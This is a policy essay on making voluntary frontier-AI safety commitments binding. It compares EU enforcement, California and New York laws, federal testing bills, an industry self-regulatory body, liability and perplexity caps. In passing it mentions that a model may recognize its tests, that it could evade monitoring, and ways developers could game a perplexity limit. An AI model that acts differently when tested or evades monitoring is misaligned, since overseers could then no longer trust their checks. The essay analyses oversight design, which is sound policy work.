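| Feature | After the objections | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers in reach | Survives within the United States | Congress and the states can still bind American developers, but not a rival in China |
| Outside checker | Survives and matters more | Uncertain tests leave more to the judgment of whoever runs them |
| Easy to check | Badly weakened for models, less so for company conduct | Tests age quickly, and a model may recognize them |
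| Worse without a deal | Weakened | Insurers cannot price the worst harms and are excluding many others |
| Counterweight | Survives, but AI has no strong one yet | Employees have knowledge and states have power, and neither has both |
| Outside money | Unchanged | It had little connection with results in the historical cases |
| Edge over rivals | Weakened as a route to good law | With so few leaders, a rule that favors them could shut out everyone else |

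The difficulty of checking compliance is the most serious problem, because every historical scheme that clearly changed behavior was easy to check. The nuclear operators' scheme suggests a partial substitute. Its inspectors had to make difficult judgments about how well a plant was run, but no plant could choose its own inspectors, and a federal agency could close a plant. The Accord's auditors have no agency with comparable power behind them.

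## What would make voluntary AI commitments binding?

The Accord has no power over companies that refuse to sign it, and each signer hires its own auditor. Governments, lawyers and AI companies have proposed at least six ways to fix one or both of these problems. The table scores each proposal on three of the seven features from the historical cases, assuming the proposal works as its backers intend.

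| Route | Refusers in reach | Outside checker | Easy to check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code backed by the AI Act | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Partly: documents | In force |
| State laws | Yes, if large | Partly | Partly: published plans, incident reports | California's in force, New York's due in 2027 |
| Federal testing law | Yes | Yes | Partly: whether a model arrived on time | Blocked in the Senate |
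| Supervised industry body | Yes | Yes | Partly: required tests | Proposal |
| Liability, insurance and appointed auditors | Partly | Yes, if someone else picks the auditor | No | Mostly proposals |
| Shared capability limits | No | No | Partly: one number | Proposal |

None of these would make a model as easy to test as a boiler, so the "partly" scores for the last feature mostly reflect checks on a company's conduct.

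### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, including American ones. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

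Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A year later, Meta's chief executive drafted the Accord, which is not backed by law.

The EU code resembles the elective workers' compensation laws, which took away the old court defenses of employers that opted out. A developer that stays out of the code loses less, because it gives up only a recognized way of proving compliance. In both cases, a company that declines the voluntary scheme is still subject to the law.

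The code also specifies in more detail than the Accord who inside a company is responsible for safety. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must describe these assignments in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A rule about resources might not have helped the OpenAI employees whose warnings were ignored, but it would have let a regulator ask whether the company was complying.

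Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that it asked providers of the riskiest models extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. As of early December, it was not known to have fined a developer.

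The main objection is that the office is too small for the job. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement started. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing criticism of the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

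American child labor laws had the same problem, but state inspectors had to visit far more factories, while the AI Office has only a dozen or so leading developers to watch. Thirty-six people might be enough to read what those companies submit, but they are probably too few to run difficult tests on every new model.

The EU code has the two features the Accord most clearly lacks. It reaches companies that refuse to sign, and companies do not choose who checks them. Developers also have a reason to prefer the code, because those who reject it face a harder argument with the regulator. The whistleblower channel could make employees a stronger counterweight to their companies. All of this depends on companies wanting to sell in Europe, and the law does little about a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices.

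### State laws and the attempts to override them

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The main duties apply only to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

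New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but stricter in places. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027.

Compensation laws and utility commissions also spread from state to state, and supporters of state AI laws hope these will too. The AI laws apply to every large developer that does business in the state, whether or not it has signed a voluntary commitment. They also turn a vague promise to be open into a report with a due date. They do less to provide outside checks, because California dropped the outside audits that the vetoed SB 1047 would have required.

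The usual objection to state AI laws is that fifty different ones would burden companies, especially smaller ones. Boiler makers had the same complaint in 1911, and they campaigned for every state to adopt one strict code. Opponents of state AI laws have mostly tried to stop the states from acting. A 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

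*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a more balanced trade in September 2026. Their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a legal duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. Safety advocates could reasonably accept this trade if the federal powers were real. The risk is that Congress would remove the states' powers at once, while the federal powers would depend on an agency's willingness to use them. Wisconsin's utility customers ended up with a similar trade.

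### A federal testing law

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has backed two bills that would make testing before release compulsory. Under the one he introduced in July, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's summary. Companies that failed to comply would be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model stayed available. The text from the U.S. Senate (2026) defines a frontier model as one that can do things that seriously threaten security or public health, or could do them after modification. That definition should stay useful longer than one based on a model's size, but it would also give companies more to argue about.

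Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have created an AI Safety Board, required access to models 45 days before release and set deadlines for reporting incidents. On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz of Texas objected (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill never got a recorded vote, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it.

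Trump and the six companies signed the Accord on the same day, but this is weak evidence that the pledge took the place of a law, because Senate talks were already in trouble. That morning, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Some Republicans also want federal rules. Representative Jay Obernolte of California introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, and its full title mentions "independent evaluation" and reporting. The industry's objections tend to focus on details like these. ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, supported one federal AI bill in general but criticized its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets. But inspectors do not have to publish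 what they see, and those from Underwriters Laboratories worked inside manufacturers' plants.

Warner has promised to keep trying, but his bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so he would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders want a bill, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that they may get a chilly response from the White House. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

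A federal law would supply more of the missing features than any state law could. It would bind every American developer, as the match tax bound every match maker, and public employees would check compliance. But, like the Hepburn bill, it would have to pass within a single Congress.

### A supervised industry body

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, proposes turning the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under government supervision. His model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm must belong to it. It has more than 3,000 members, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve its rules and can change them.

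Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require any company above a certain size to join the forum. Size could be measured by computing power, revenue or research spending. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, whom the agency would have to approve. The forum would write rules, including ones on minimum testing periods and outside audits. Small changes, like an updated test, would take effect at once unless the agency stepped in. Larger ones would go through public comment and need approval within months.

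Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a set limit on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run more safety tests and submit the results before release. If it released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. The agency could also sue if the forum did nothing.

The plan would fix almost every weakness shown in the forum's scores. xAI, which Thomas says was the only major American developer outside the forum, would have to join. Members would still pay for inspections but could not choose their inspectors, as at the nuclear operators' institute. The independent directors might also provide a modest check.

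Thomas admits that an industry body could end up serving its members, and that an AI version would have perhaps a dozen, each with unusual political influence. He replies that a dozen companies would be much easier for the agency to watch than 3,000, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. Both points are fair, but they don't fully answer the objection, because utility commissions also watched a few companies closely and still favored them. The supervising agency would need its own engineers and a willingness to overrule the forum, and Congress could deprive it of both.

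Others want the industry to act before Congress does. City Journal describes a "Digital Technology Regulatory Authority" that companies would design and Congress would later empower. *Governing AI Without Agencies* suggests that, until then, the government could encourage such bodies by tying federal purchasing to their benchmarks. A company that refused to meet the benchmarks would lose government contracts, a penalty that needs no new law. But the penalty would depend on which administration was in office.

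Antitrust law complicates any such plan, because competitors who agree to delay their products or limit what they sell can break the law even if their motive is safety. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint testing. In a 2026 article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, he warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Three months later, subscribers sued the companies whose leaders had endorsed a coordinated slowdown.

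Congress wrote the stockbrokers' organization into law, so firms can agree on standards of conduct without antitrust liability. The Hepburn bill of 1908 was meant to do something similar, though one version also protected companies that had not registered. An antitrust exemption for AI companies would be easier to defend if it covered only agreements that a public agency had approved and excluded agreements on prices.

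### Liability, insurance and who picks the auditor

Lawsuits could push AI developers toward a deal, as they pushed employers toward workers' compensation, and a state could then offer protection from lawsuits in return for useful concessions. California's SB 813, which was pending in April 2026, takes this approach. It would set up a commission to license "independent verification organizations" and give AI companies that pass their checks some protection from liability.

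The bill would give developers a reason to want a deal and a verifier licensed by someone else. Its success would depend on how much the protection from liability was worth, and few courts have yet made a frontier developer pay for a dangerous model. If Congress shielded developers from liability without requiring anything in return, as the White House asked in March 2026, a state would have little left to offer. The bill could also fail if verifiers competed for customers by being lenient, because companies would then get the protection without becoming much safer.

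Thomas mainly objects that liability comes too late for a catastrophe. A company that causes one will probably go bankrupt, so it has little reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. Insurance only partly solves this. Private insurers cover each American nuclear plant for $500 million, less than the coverage on a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides further coverage above that.

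He is more hopeful that insurers can reduce ordinary carelessness. After decades of failure, cybersecurity insurers have recently reduced their customers' risk, mostly by requiring basic steps such as installing software updates promptly. A sealed test environment is arguably a similar basic step, and an insurer could ask for proof of one.

The simplest improvement to the Accord would be to change who picks the auditor. A company could still pay the auditor, as manufacturers paid Underwriters Laboratories, but CAISI or another public body would approve the choice and receive the report. Meta's 2019 privacy order already works roughly this way. The change would add an outside check for little money. It would not apply to a company that refused to sign, and a government friendly to the industry might approve friendly auditors.

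### Agreed limits on capability

The companies' boldest idea is a shared limit on how capable their models can become. The limit is meant to end the dilemma described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which no company wants to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed July's call for government help with a slowdown.

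On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring such a limit by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). At each point in a text, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower.

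Sam Altman and Greg Brockman expanded this into a proposal on November 30. AI developers would agree on thresholds, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough to go past one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not name the first limit, say who would check it or explain what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI says it paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it uses this to argue that everyone should be made to stop together.

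Perplexity is attractive because it is a number, like the pressure in a boiler, and most AI safety promises contain no such measure. But it can mislead because it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't cover the other main stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for doing them well.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main criticism on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, and showed how badly loss can rank models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broad measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149,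 so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

Kaplan had two other objections. A developer could easily slip under the limit by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. A cap could also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Alongside loss, he wants developers to track the ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would give a truer picture but are much harder to measure than loss. Kaplan's company competes with OpenAI, though his figures do not depend on his motives.

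Outside researchers have tried to estimate how much a cap would help. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 percent as fast as the best ones (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the slowdown would necessarily be that large, since companies would put more effort into everything the cap did not cover.

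Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the cap anyway, but only with an outside adjudicator. To show how a company could cheat, they describe a model that never predicts the letter "Z". It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gave zero probability to a letter that appears in text. An auditor would spot that trick at once but would probably miss subtler ones, so auditors would have to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods during a cap and could use them all at once when it ended.

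Without such an adjudicator, a shared limit is closest to the national standard for fire hose couplings, which was widely ignored despite broad endorsement. A limit would partly supply one of the missing features, by making commitments easier to check, but none of the others. It would be much stronger as part of one of the other routes, for instance as a rule that a supervised forum enforced. In that case, a statutory exemption would also protect the companies from the next antitrust suit.

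### Would binding rules protect the leaders or freeze bad standards?

Some critics think the largest companies want strict rules. Anthropic attracts this suspicion most often. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race, and he did not think its chief executive should set the pace for everyone.

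The records of U.S. Steel and the electric utilities give these critics some support. Anthropic's side argues, in a reply reposted by The Code, that the laws Anthropic backed exempt smaller companies altogether, and that it wants tougher tests for the leading models than for those behind them. Thomas adds that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so compliance costs would deter few serious entrants.

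The reply is convincing about start-ups, because a testing rule that applies only to the best models slows the leaders and gives followers time to catch up. It is less convincing about licensing, or any rule that lets existing members judge a newcomer. The Wisconsin commission kept competitors out by controlling entry, not by making paperwork expensive. An AI law with size thresholds and no power to refuse new entrants would avoid most of that problem.

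The other fear is that Congress would lock in a bad standard. City Journal quotes law professor Aram Gavoor, who warns that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline", and concludes that the companies should frame the rules themselves. That remedy is odd because the essay also warns of capture by "the loudest voices with the deepest pockets", who would then be writing the rules.

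The warning is sound, and the argument over perplexity illustrates it. If Congress had written a limit on pretraining loss into law when GPT-4o was new, the law would have treated o1 as no more advanced than GPT-4o and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. That is another reason for a statute to name the testers, set their powers and let them choose the test, as Massachusetts did with its boiler board.
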